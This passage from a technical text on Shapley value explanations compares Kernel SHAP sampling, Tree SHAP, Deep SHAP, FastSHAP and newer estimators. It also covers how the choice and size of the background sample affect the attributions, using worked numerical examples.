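The number of composite inputs is the number of coalitions times the number of background rows. The SHAP library uses 2M + 2,048 samples by default, according to its current documentation. With twenty features (M = 20), this is 2,088 samples. A background sample of 100 rows then requires 208,800 model calls, plus 101 for the explained input and the background rows. At 100 calls a second, one explanation takes about 35 minutes. With a single reference, it would take about 21 seconds.

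The documentation describes this setting as the number of times to re-evaluate the model for each prediction, which is easy to misread. Seldon's page, which covers a wrapper around the same library, more accurately calls it the number of subsets. A user who pays for each call to a language model can estimate the number of calls beforehand by multiplying this setting by the number of references.

Both libraries encourage small background samples. For larger problems, SHAP's documentation suggests a single reference value or a clustered summary of the data, and Alibi warns users who supply more than 300 rows. With twenty features and the default settings, 300 rows would require 626,400 calls to the model.

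Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, show that the regression still converges to the right values when each sampled coalition is evaluated with a single random draw of whatever the value function averages over. They use this to speed up two methods for explaining a model's overall behavior. For a marginal attribution, it would mean using one background row per coalition instead of all of them. Each coalition's value would be noisier, but the same number of model evaluations would cover far more coalitions.

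When there are few features, the default budget covers every coalition. Eleven features have 2,048 coalitions, fewer than the default of 2,070, so sampling is unnecessary. The R package *kernelshap* likewise computes exact values by default for up to eight features. With twenty features, the default of 2,088 covers about 0.2% of coalitions. For a fifty-word prompt with every word as a feature, the default of 2,148 covers about two in every trillion.

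Another default that matters at least as much is feature selection. Since version 0.47.0, the SHAP library has used a penalized regression to select ten features before the final fit. With twenty features, at least ten therefore get an attribution of zero, whatever their Shapley values, and in the fifty-word prompt at least forty words would. This can help when only a few features matter, as in the tree that used 3 of 100, but Lundberg and Lee's theorem requires a regression with no penalty. Turning the selection off makes sense for anyone who wants an estimate of every Shapley value.

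### Error from sampling coalitions

Sampling too few coalitions can mislead in the same way as sampling too few orders. If we sample only {a} and {c} for 10ab + 5c, their values are 0 and 5, so the regression gives a zero credit and c a credit of 5. The constraint on the total then gives the remaining 10 to b. If another run happens to draw {b} and {c}, the attributions of a and b are reversed:

| Coalitions sampled | a | b | c | Sum |
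| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a}, {c} | 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| {b}, {c} | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| all | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Each row sums to 15 because the regression enforces the total, so a user cannot detect sampling error by checking that the attributions add up.

The error comes from the interaction between a and b. If a value function has no interactions, the linear formula fits every coalition, so any sample large enough to determine the coefficients gives the correct answer. The number of coalitions needed therefore depends on both the number of features and how strongly they interact in the value function.

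### Sampling in pairs

Paired sampling adds the complement of every sampled coalition, which contains all the features that the coalition leaves out. In the first run above, {a} would bring in {b, c}, and {c} would bring in {a, b}. Write S̄ for the complement of S. When both are in the sample, the regression's best estimate of the total credit for the features in S is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\,v(S) - v(\varnothing)\,\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\,v(F) - v(\bar S)\,\bigr]$$

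This is the average of what S adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins last. For {a}, these amounts are 0 and 10, so the estimate is 5. For {c}, both amounts are 5, so the estimate is also 5. The constraint leaves 5 for b, so all three attributions are now correct.

The same thing happens whenever no interaction involves more than two features. An interaction between two members of S counts in full whether S joins first or last. An interaction between a member and a non-member counts only when S joins last, so averaging the two cases gives S half of it, which is the Shapley share. Herren and colleagues report a related result that the 2M coalitions with only one feature present or only one absent (40 coalitions for twenty features) are enough to divide single effects and pairwise interactions correctly. When interactions involve three or more features, pairing reduces the error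 but may not remove it.

Covert and Lee measured the benefit on four datasets by counting how many samples each estimator needed to reach the same average squared error. They explained 100 inputs per dataset, with 100 runs for each input. The figures are multiples of the number of samples the fastest estimator needed.

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
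| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased | 380.63 | 176.45 | 17,437.44 | 90.40 |
| Unbiased, paired | 128.60 | 90.61 | 422.17 | 40.44 |
| Original | 12.74 | 7.41 | 13.74 | 2.49 |
| Original, paired | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pairing made the original Kernel SHAP about nine times faster on average, with speedups ranging from 2.5 to 14 times. Covert and Lee also prove that pairing reduces the variance of the unbiased estimator if the value function meets a certain condition, but they could not derive a comparable result for the original.

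### Why the unbiased estimator does worse

Covert and Lee developed the unbiased estimator because nobody had shown that the errors of the original Kernel SHAP estimator average out to zero. The original converges to the Shapley values as the sample grows, but its average over many runs might differ slightly from them at any given sample size.

To see how the two differ, let Z be a list of M ones and zeros that marks which features are in a randomly drawn coalition. The solution of the regression depends on two quantities:

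$$A = \mathbb{E}[ZZ^{\top}], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Z\,(v(Z) - v(\varnothing))\bigr]$$

The matrix A contains the probability that each pair of features is present together, and b combines the presence of each feature with the coalition's value. Writing **1** for a list of M ones, the attributions are

$$\phi = A^{-1}\left(b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^{\top}A^{-1}b - v(F) + v(\varnothing)}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right)$$

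The fraction adjusts the coefficients so they have the right sum. The original Kernel SHAP estimates both A and b from the same sampled coalitions. But A depends only on the sampling probabilities, not on the model, so the unbiased version calculates A exactly and estimates only b.

The table shows worse results with the exact A than with an estimate. This is likely because the errors in A and b partly cancel in the original method. Suppose the value function has no interactions. If a feature appears too often in the sample, it affects both estimates in the same way, and the solution is still correct. With the exact A, the error in b carries through to the solution.

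In 250 runs on one prediction from the census data, Covert and Lee found that variance accounted for nearly all the error of both estimators and that the original had virtually no bias. They recommend the original for practical use. The unbiased version is valuable for theory because its variance is much easier to analyze.

### Which coalitions the library uses

The SHAP library combines sampling with partial enumeration. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) describes the procedure from the source code of version 0.46. The library starts with the coalitions that have one feature present or one absent, then moves to two present or two absent, and so on toward the middle. It includes all the coalitions of a given size if random sampling would be expected to draw that many anyway. It then uses the rest of its budget on random coalitions of the remaining sizes.

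With twenty features and the default budget, this rule includes all 420 coalitions that have only one or two features present, or only one or two absent. That leaves 1,668 draws for the roughly one million coalitions of other sizes. The library may finish with fewer distinct coalitions than requested because it stops after a fixed number of draws, even if many were duplicates.

Olsen and Jullum noticed that the library pairs the sampled coalitions except those with exactly half the features, which exist only when M is even. They could not tell whether this was deliberate. Pairing these coalitions as well made the estimates more accurate in their simulations.

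Their main proposal concerns the weights. Two coalitions of the same size have the same weight in the full regression, but if the sampler happens to draw one of them three times and the other once, the fit gives the first three times the influence. Olsen and Jullum replace the number of draws with its expected value for a coalition that comes up at least once. If p is the probability of drawing coalition S on a single draw, and L is the number of draws, the new weight is proportional to

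$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^{L}}$$

The denominator is the probability that S comes up at least once. With ten features and 100 draws, each sampled single-feature coalition counts as about 2.28 draws and each sampled five-feature coalition as about 1.01, however often it came up. Using the kernel weight p alone ignores the many coalitions missing from the sample, and Olsen and Jullum found that this performs poorly unless the sample includes nearly every coalition.

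They tested the corrected weights on simulated data with ten and twenty features and on an eleven-feature dataset of Portuguese red wines. Combined with full pairing and the SHAP library's partial enumeration, the corrected weights needed 50% to 95% fewer coalitions than unpaired sampling for the same accuracy, 25% to 50% fewer than ordinary paired sampling, and 5% to 50% fewer than the SHAP library.

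These tests used conditional attributions, while Kernel SHAP usually estimates marginal ones. Olsen and Jullum say that their method applies equally to both, and the formula for the weights does not depend on the choice, but the size of the gain may differ. In one of their simulations, which used a linear model with correlated features, the best strategies needed between about 2,000 and 300,000 coalitions out of a million. The interactions in that simulation came from the conditional value function. With marginal filling, the same model would have no interactions, and a few dozen coalitions would give the exact answer.

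### Deciding when to stop

The default of 2M + 2,048 coalitions does not depend on the model, so it may be far too many for one model and too few for another. Covert and Lee propose estimating the error during the run. The variance of the unbiased estimator falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled coalitions, so halving the typical error takes four times as many coalitions. The variance of the original estimator appears to fall at the same rate in their experiments, although they could not prove it.

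We can estimate the original method's error by dividing the sample of n coalitions into batches of m and computing attributions from each batch. The variance among these batch estimates, multiplied by m/n, approximates the variance of the final result. This requires no extra model calls. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. They can also forecast how many coalitions this will take. In their tests, the forecasts were somewhat too high at first and became more accurate as the run continued.

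This rule keeps errors small compared with the overall spread, but it can't guarantee that two features with similar attributions are ranked correctly. Suppose two words have Shapley values of 0.30 and 0.28, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The word with the lower value will get the higher estimate in about 32% of runs. Reducing this to about 2% would take 18 times as many coalitions.

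### Random seeds and text

A random seed determines which coalitions Kernel SHAP samples. Running it twice with the same seed gives the same attributions, so the result is reproducible but not necessarily accurate. Changing the seed while keeping the model, input and references fixed shows how much the attributions depend on which coalitions were sampled.

Shapley estimates for text can vary greatly with the random seed. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) compared estimates for the same texts under different seeds. The top-ranked features often had little overlap, especially in longer texts, and the estimates took thousands of model evaluations to become stable. We would expect this when each word is a feature, because the number of coalitions grows exponentially with the length of the text. The meaning of a word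 also often depends on several others, which creates the interactions that cause sampling error.

A list of the five most important words from a single run is therefore weak evidence that those words matter most. A simple test is to repeat the run with several seeds. If the top words change, the remedy is to use more coalitions or to group words into phrases or sentences to reduce the number of features. Stable results show only that the coalition sample is large enough. If every run uses the same small background sample, every run has the same error from that sample, so comparing them won't reveal it.

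## Other Shapley estimators and the references they use

Kernel SHAP treats the model as a black box and takes its references from whatever background sample the user supplies. Other estimators use the structure of a decision tree, a neural network or a text to reduce computation, and some require no dataset from the user. They still need a substitute for absent features, which may be counts stored in a tree, a padding symbol or what a second model learned from its training data.

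### Permutation sampling

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's estimator uses the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orderings of the features. To score a feature, it draws a random ordering and a random reference, then runs the model on two composite inputs. Both take the features that come before the scored feature from the explained input and those that come after it from the reference. The scored feature has its explained value in the first input and its reference value in the second. Subtracting the second output from the first gives one sample of the feature's contribution, and the attribution is the average of many such samples.

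A variant called ApproShapley follows each order from start to finish, switching one feature at a time from its reference value to its explained value. This takes M + 1 model calls and gives one sample for every feature, whereas scoring the features separately would take 2M calls. The differences between successive outputs add up to f(x) − f(r), so the attributions have the right sum. With twenty features, an order takes 21 calls. The 208,800 calls that Kernel SHAP makes by default with 100 background rows would be enough for about 9,900 orders, each with its own reference.

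Following each order backwards as well reduces the error, much as pairing does in Kernel SHAP. For the model 10ab + 5c with reference (0, 0, 0), the order (a, b, c) assigns 0 to a, 10 to b and 5 to c, while the reverse order assigns 10 to a, 0 to b and 5 to c. Averaging these two orders is enough to get the correct value of 5 for each feature.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues compared these estimators on gradient-boosted trees. They used one fixed reference for simplicity, because they were testing the estimators and not the rules for absent features. Paired Kernel SHAP converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, adaptive methods were fastest. These score each feature separately and spend more samples on features whose contributions vary most. They were probably faster because many of the 280 features hardly matter, and an adaptive method can stop sampling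 those. When Chen and colleagues added 100 features with no effect to the ten-feature dataset, the adaptive methods slowed down least, which supports this explanation.

### Tree SHAP

Tree SHAP computes attributions for a decision tree from the tree itself. Its interventional form computes exact marginal attributions one leaf and one reference at a time, which avoids enumerating coalitions.

A leaf is reached only by inputs that pass every test on the path to it. Let p be the number of features on the path whose explained values pass while their reference values fail, and q the number for which the opposite holds. If both values pass, the feature makes no difference to this leaf, and if both fail, no composite input reaches it. A composite input therefore reaches the leaf only when all p features are present and all q are absent. One of the p features adds the leaf's value if it is the last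 of them to arrive and none of the q has arrived yet. One of the q features takes the value away if it is the first of them to arrive and all of the p are already there. In a random order, these events have the probabilities

$$\frac{(p-1)!\,q!}{(p+q)!} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{p!\,(q-1)!}{(p+q)!}$$

Multiplying by the leaf's value and summing over the leaves gives the attributions for one reference. For example, a leaf with value 10 might require a = 1 and b = 1. If both features are 1 in the explained input and 0 in the reference, then p is 2 and q is 0, so each feature gets 5.

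The computation takes time proportional to the size of the tree and the number of references. For an ensemble that sums its trees, additivity lets us explain each tree separately and add the results. Chen and colleagues report that, of the model-specific methods in their survey, only this one and the formula for linear models have neither bias nor sampling error for marginal attributions.

Path-dependent Tree SHAP needs no background sample. When it reaches a test on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training rows that took it. The references are still the training data, stored as counts at each branch. This approximates the conditional value function, because the counts below a branch describe only the rows that reached it. The approximation can be poor, since it conditions on the tests higher up the tree and not on every feature in the coalition.

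Suppose two binary features, a and b, are both 1 in 40% of the training rows and both 0 in another 40%. In 10% of the rows only a is 1, and in the last 10% only b is 1. The model outputs 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the explained input is (1, 1). A tree can compute this function by testing either a or b first.

| | Marginal | Conditional | Path-dependent, a tested first | Path-dependent, b tested first |
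| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v(none) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| v(a) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| v(b) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| v(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of a | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Attribution of b | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The marginal and conditional rules give a and b equal credit. The path-dependent method gives the feature that the tree tests first three times as much credit as the other, although the two trees give the same output for every input. When only b is present and the tree tests a first, the method sends half the weight down each branch, as it would for any input, and does not account for b = 1 making a = 1 more likely.

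### Deep SHAP and expected gradients

Deep SHAP explains neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, which runs the network on the explained input and on one reference, records how much each unit's value differs between the two, and passes credit for the difference in output back through the layers. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) shows how DeepLIFT's rules relate to Shapley values. The simplest rule, Rescale, divides the change in a unit's output among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributes to the change in the weighted sum entering the unit.

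For a single unit that computes max(0, 2a + b − 2), with explained input (1, 1) and reference (0, 0), the sum inside rises by 3, from −2 to 1, and a accounts for 2 of that. The output rises from 0 to 1, so Rescale gives 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b. The exact single-reference attributions are 1/2 each, because neither feature alone can raise the output above 0. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, so checking efficiency would not reveal the error. A second rule, RevealCancel, separates the inputs that raise the sum inside from those that lower it and computes exact Shapley values for the two groups. Here both inputs raise that sum, so RevealCancel would give the same answer as Rescale.

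Lundberg and Lee's original version of Deep SHAP used one reference, the average of the inputs. Chen, Lundberg and Lee instead explain the output against each background input separately and average the results, which gives the marginal attribution if the separate attributions are exact. They used 1,000 random references in their image and mortality examples. The amount of computation grows with the size of the network and the number of references, but not with the number of coalitions.

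Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced in 2019, also requires access to the network. The method draws a reference r from the background sample and a random point on the straight line from r to the explained input x. It multiplies the gradient of the output at that point by xᵢ − rᵢ for each feature, and averages the products over many draws. It extends integrated gradients, which does the same with a single fixed reference.

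In the example above, the unit is active over the last third of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Its gradient there is 2 for a and 1 for b, so the average is again 2/3 and 1/3. More draws would not remove the difference from the Shapley value, because gradient methods of this kind estimate the Aumann–Shapley value. That value assigns credit by adding features in small fractions instead of all at once, and it can differ from the Shapley value when the model has interactions.

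### L-Shapley and C-Shapley

In text, the words that change a word's effect are often next to it. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a negative film review with the phrase "not heartwarming or entertaining". "Not" has little sentiment alone, and its effect depends mostly on the adjectives that follow.

L-Shapley, where L stands for local, scores a word by applying the ordinary Shapley formula to coalitions of words at most k positions away, treating all other words as absent. Scoring M words takes 2²ᵏM model calls, so a fifty-word prompt needs 200 calls for k = 1 and 800 for k = 2.

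C-Shapley, where C stands for connected, uses only unbroken phrases. It would consider "not heartwarming" but not "It not heartwarming", which skips a word and would rarely occur in real text. If U is a phrase of u words that includes word i, the weight on the contribution of i to U is

$$\frac{2}{u(u+1)(u+2)}$$

This is the probability that, in a random order, i arrives after the other words of the phrase but before the words on either side of the phrase. C-Shapley thus assumes that words separated by a gap do not interact. A regression version needs only the phrases themselves, and a fifty-word prompt has 194 phrases of up to four words.

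The same definitions apply to images, with neighboring pixels in place of neighboring words. L-Shapley is impractical for images unless the features are patches, because a 32 × 32 image would require about sixteen thousand model calls even with the smallest neighborhood.

Neither method needs a dataset, but both need a reference. The experiments used padding for text and average pixel strength for images. The choice of reference matters more here than in an ordinary Shapley attribution because nearly all of the text is absent from every model call. With fifty words and k = 2, at least 45 are padding in each call, so the scores reflect how the model treats short fragments. They would miss the effect of an instruction at the start of a prompt that changes the meaning of its last sentence.

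Chen, Song and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most 4ε for L-Shapley and 6ε for C-Shapley, where ε measures how much a feature still depends on distant features once the nearby ones are known. But these theorems concern conditional distributions and do not directly cover scores computed with padding. They also tested both methods on three text classifiers, using four model calls per word, by replacing the top-ranked words with padding and measuring the drop in the model's log-odds. L-Shapley did best on film reviews, and both methods beat Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling on news articles. On a recurrent network that classified questions and answers, C-Shapley did best by a large margin, while L-Shapley with k = 1 did poorly. Since padding was also the reference, the results are little evidence of whether another reference would pick out the same words.

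### FastSHAP

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a second model, called the explainer, to output attributions directly. Training needs no examples of correct Shapley values. Each step draws an input x from the training data and a coalition S with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel. The explainer predicts attributions φⱼ(x), and training adjusts it to reduce

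$$\Bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j(x)\Bigr)^2$$

This method solves Kernel SHAP's regression for a whole population of inputs at once. The tabular version enforces efficiency by dividing any gap between the predicted total and the correct total equally among the features. This correction either moves the estimates closer to the true Shapley values or leaves them unchanged.

FastSHAP's training loop works with any value function. By default, it uses a surrogate model to approximate the conditional value function, so the original model only has to process complete inputs. What it means for a feature to be absent then depends on the inputs used to train the surrogate, even though users supply no dataset when they request an explanation. Comparing an applicant with a different population would require training a new surrogate and a new explainer.

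On three tabular datasets, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per explanation to match the explainer's accuracy, and the best version of permutation sampling needed 200 to 500. The test inputs came from the same datasets as the training inputs, so the comparison is weaker evidence for unusual inputs.

FastSHAP's main advantage is its speed when there are many inputs to explain. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, it explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, compared with 5.39 minutes for Deep SHAP and 453.69 minutes for Kernel SHAP with a single reference. But training took 693.57 minutes, so FastSHAP saves time over Kernel SHAP only after about 1,500 images. For a single input, it makes sense only if a trained explainer already exists.

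Researchers call this approach amortization. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a 2026 audit of Shapley benchmarks, uses it as an experimental control when comparing value functions, because using a different algorithm for each function can make it hard to separate the effects of their definitions from estimation noise.

| Method | Access required | What it estimates | Cost of one explanation | Where the reference comes from |
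| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation sampling | Queries | Shapley values for any value function | M + 1 calls per order | Usually a background sample |
| Interventional Tree SHAP | The tree | Exact marginal attributions | Tree size × number of references | A background sample or one reference |
| Path-dependent Tree SHAP | The tree and its counts | Approximate conditional attributions | Number of leaves × depth² | Training counts at each branch |
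| Deep SHAP | Network internals | Approximate marginal attributions | Network size × number of references | A background sample |
| Expected gradients | Gradients | Average Aumann–Shapley values | One gradient per draw | A background sample |
| L-Shapley (text) | Queries | Shapley values within a neighborhood | 2²ᵏM calls | Padding, in the original tests |
| C-Shapley (text) | Queries | Contributions to unbroken phrases | About k²M calls | Padding, in the original tests |
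| FastSHAP | Queries for training | Approximate conditional attributions by default | One run of the explainer, after training | The surrogate's training data |

### When exact computation is feasible

Interventional Tree SHAP is fast because it exploits the structure of trees. Marzouk and colleagues identify which other models allow exact computation in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" in the table means that no polynomial-time method exists for the whole class of models, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

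| Model | Single reference | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles that predict a number | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial for independent features, otherwise hard in general |
| Weighted automata | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial for independent features, otherwise hard in general |
| Tree ensembles that vote on a class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
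| Sigmoid and recurrent ReLU neural networks | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Weighted automata process a sequence one symbol at a time by multiplying matrices. The polynomial-time results for marginal attributions also hold when the references come not from a list of rows but from a hidden Markov model, which generates data through a chain of unobserved states. For these models, a user could therefore replace the background sample with a fitted distribution and still compute exact attributions.

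Even with a single reference, Shapley values are hard to compute for some models, as the proof for voting ensembles shows. In the proof, the explained input is all ones and the reference is all zeros, so each coalition assigns true or false to every feature. For a logical formula with m clauses, the ensemble has one tree per clause, which votes yes only if its clause holds and an extra feature equals 1. It also has m − 1 trees that always vote no, so a majority requires a yes from every clause tree. The extra feature therefore gets a positive attribution exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one exists is a standard NP-complete problem. An ensemble that adds its trees' outputs avoids this difficulty because we can explain each tree separately.

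These worst-case results explain why general-purpose methods for neural networks have to approximate. Computing exact attributions may still be feasible for a particular network with few features.

### More efficient estimators

For black-box models, recent work has concentrated on getting more accuracy from each model call. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) introduces Leverage SHAP, which modifies Kernel SHAP to sample coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores. A leverage score measures how much one data point, here a coalition, can influence a regression. The score of a coalition of size s is one divided by the number of coalitions of that size, so every size is equally likely to be sampled. With twenty features, coalitions with one feature present or one absent make up about 30% of Kernel SHAP's samples and about 11% of Leverage SHAP's.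 The number of model calls Leverage SHAP needs for a guaranteed level of accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many estimators have the same main source of error. With n independently sampled coalitions, the mean squared error for feature i is approximately

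$$\frac{1}{n}\,\operatorname{Var}\!\left[\frac{\rho_i(S)}{q(S)}\bigl(v(S) - h(S)\bigr)\right]$$

Here ρᵢ(S) is the number that multiplies v(S) in the Shapley formula, q(S) is the probability of sampling S, and h is an approximation to v with Shapley values that are easy to compute. An estimator can therefore improve by using a better q for sampling coalitions or a better h. The original Kernel SHAP implicitly uses the best linear fit as h, while Covert and Lee's unbiased version uses zero. The unbiased version's error therefore still includes everything a linear formula could have predicted, which helps explain why it did so much worse in their tests.

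The approximation becomes reliable once n is of the order of M log⁴M for Kernel SHAP and M log²M for Leverage SHAP, if the model's outputs are bounded and the main error term is not unusually small. Liu and colleagues use the approximation to design the estimator EASE. EASE uses a pilot sample of coalitions to set how often each coalition size is sampled, then computes the estimate from a second sample. They report lower errors than existing methods with the same number of evaluations.

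*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives a general explanation of why paired sampling works. In the Shapley formula, the values of a coalition and its complement, v(S) and v(S̄), have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, so whatever the two values have in common cancels out and only half their difference matters. Pairing removes the common part before it can add noise. The paper's estimator, OddSHAP, fits interactions to the remaining part and does best with larger budgets.

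Another approach uses the results so far to choose each new coalition. *ShaplEIG* (2026) fits a statistical model to the coalition values already observed, then evaluates the coalition expected to reveal the most about the attributions. Refitting after every evaluation is slow. *ShapleyOG* (2026) speeds this up by modeling only the part of v that OddSHAP uses. It reports better results than non-adaptive methods in the same total time when each model call takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand calls are enough. It is therefore a plausible option for slow models such as large language models.

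All these estimators take v as given. Suppose a user wants marginal attributions for a whole population but has a background sample of only K rows. Write v_K for the value function that averages over those rows. The error of an estimate φ̂ᵢ is then

$$\hat\phi_i - \phi_i(v_{\text{marg}}) = \bigl[\hat\phi_i - \phi_i(v_K)\bigr] + \bigl[\phi_i(v_K) - \phi_i(v_{\text{marg}})\bigr]$$

Evaluating more coalitions, or choosing them better, shrinks the first bracket. The second bracket depends only on which rows are in the background sample. Neither measures whether that population was the right comparison. In the two-reference example for 10ab + 5c, the exact attributions gave all the credit for the product to a with one reference and to b with the other, and no estimator could have determined which reference to use.

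## What averaging over a background sample does to one explanation

Some of the error from the choice of background rows is noise, which shrinks as the sample grows. Averaging also has effects that would remain even if every input in the population were used as a reference.

### Noise from a finite sample

In a linear model, a feature with weight w gets the attribution w(x − r̄), where r̄ is the feature's mean over the background sample. If the sample is K rows drawn at random and the feature has standard deviation σ in the population, the standard error of the attribution is

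$$\frac{|w|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}$$

Suppose a model adds 2 points to an applicant's score per year of age, and ages in the population have a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15 years. For a 50-year-old applicant, the attribution to age against the whole population is 10 points. Estimating it from a background sample gives a standard error of 6 points with 25 rows and 3 points with 100. With 25 rows, about 5% of samples would give a negative attribution, and the applicant would be told that age lowered the score. With 100 rows this almost never happens, but reducing the standard error to 0.3 points would take 10,000 rows.

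The noise is the same for everyone explained with the same sample. Applicants aged 50 and 40 get attributions of 2(50 − r̄) and 2(40 − r̄), which differ by 20 whatever the sample mean r̄ is. If each applicant gets a fresh sample of 25 rows, the difference has a standard error of about 8.5. So it makes sense to reuse one sample when comparing people, although the noise may not cancel completely in a nonlinear model.

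Few models are linear, but any marginal attribution is a mean of single-reference attributions, so Merrick and Taly use the ordinary 95% confidence interval for a mean:

$$\bar\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{K}}$$

Here sᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i's attributions across the references. If the estimator is unbiased and each reference gets its own random feature orders, the interval also accounts for the error from sampling coalitions.

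They applied this to a model that predicts hourly bike rentals from five features. For one prediction of 210 rentals, a random sample of 100 references gave the hour of the day an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. The interval for whether it was a working day also included zero. When they used the whole test set, the interval for the hour narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1, so the estimate from 100 references had the wrong sign. The new interval is about a tenth as wide, as we would expect with roughly a hundred times as many references.

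### How many rows are enough

The SHAP documentation has suggested 100 random rows as an adequate background sample. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, tested sizes from 100 to 1,000 on records of 44,918 intensive-care admissions. They trained a small neural network to predict whether the patient would die, then used the SHAP library's explainer for deep networks to explain its predictions for 13,476 held-out admissions. For each size, they drew 100 background samples and compared the results.

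Part of the study compares rankings of the variables by global importance, which is the sum of a variable's absolute attributions over all the explained admissions. Two scores measure how well a pair of rankings agrees, and both equal 1 for identical rankings. BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, depends on whether variables that are adjacent in one ranking are also adjacent in the other. The Jaccard index depends only on whether the same variables fall in the same quarter of both rankings.

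| Background rows | BLEU | Jaccard | Variance for age | Variance for heart rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.432 | 0.868 | 153.31 | 26.71 |
| 500 | 0.557 | 0.904 | 22.16 | 8.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.644 | 0.924 | 11.21 | 5.20 |

Even with small background samples, variables mostly fell in the right quarter of the ranking, but their exact order still changed from sample to sample with 1,000 rows. The middle of the ranking was the least stable. With 100 rows, the BLEU score was 0.478 for the top quarter, 0.269 for the second quarter and 0.619 for the bottom quarter.

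These rankings probably make individual explanations look more stable than they are. In a linear model, an error in the reference mean increases the absolute attribution for patients on one side of the mean and decreases it for those on the other. These changes largely cancel over thousands of patients, but each patient's attribution still contains the full error.

The variances in the last two columns are better evidence for single inputs, because Yuan and colleagues computed them for each admission before adding them up. With random sampling, the variance should fall tenfold when the background sample grows from 100 to 1,000 rows. The actual reductions ranged from about 5-fold for heart rate to about 23-fold for sodium. But the calculation uses absolute attributions, so a variable whose attribution moves from 0.1 to −0.1 counts as unchanged. The variances may therefore leave out some of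 the instability that would matter most to a patient or doctor. The study also covers only one dataset and one kind of model.

Hentschel (2026) isolates this noise more cleanly in a working paper, *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*. Using a neural network that classified small images of handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, Hentschel redrew a background sample of 100 training images 1,000 times while keeping the network, the explained images and the coalition seed fixed. The attributions typically changed by about 10% of their usual size, and two runs shared about 92% of their ten most important pixels.

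That is much less noise than in the bike example, where 100 references were too few to determine the sign. No single sample size suits every model, so it is better to start with a modest sample, compute the interval, and add rows if the interval is too wide for the decision at hand. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many model calls.

### Choosing the rows without chance

Hentschel proposes choosing background rows by their model outputs instead of at random. The method computes the model's average output, selects observed rows whose outputs are close to it, and adjusts the selection until the rows' mean output is as close as possible to that average. The same model and data always give the same background sample, so repeated explanations do not vary.

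The selected rows answer a different question, however. One of Hentschel's examples uses the model

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$$

with two independent features that have mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 2. Since the model has no interactions, each feature's attribution is its own term minus the average of that term over the references. At the input (0, 0), the output is 1, so there is a difference of −1 to divide. Against the whole population, the first feature gets −1 and the second gets 0. Working back from the averages that Hentschel reports, the selected rows would give about −0.44 and −0.56 instead.

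The second feature gets more than half of the credit even though its value in this input is exactly the population mean, because rows with outputs near 2 tend to have above-average values of that feature. The attributions now explain why the input differs from inputs that the model scores as average. That comparison may well be useful, but stability is not a reason to choose it, since saving one random sample and reusing it would also make repeated explanations identical.

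Hentschel acknowledges three limits. If few rows have outputs near the average, the selection has to include rows further away. The composite inputs can still be unrealistic. The background sample is also fixed only for a given dataset and model, so collecting new data or retraining can change it.

### The average answers a question about a population

With unlimited data, the marginal attributions account for the difference between this output and the average output. Someone who asks which parts of an input matter may not have that comparison in mind. Suppose the model adds 2 points per year of age and the applicant is 50, the population mean. Age gets an attribution of zero because the applicant's age is average. A reader could easily conclude that the model ignores age, even though an applicant a year older would score 2 points more.

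Merrick and Taly accept that the result depends on the comparison and argue that any explanation should. They cite psychology research suggesting that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one, and that what counts as normal depends on who is asking. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know why it did not get an A−, so the useful references are the essays that got an A− rather than the whole class. On this view, the user should choose the background sample deliberately because it helps determine which question the explanation answers.

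In one example, a model rejected a loan application from a borrower with a high income. The model gave a default risk of 0.28, and the lender's assumed rule was to accept the 15% of applications with the lowest risk. The average risk was 0.14 for all applications and 0.05 for the accepted ones.

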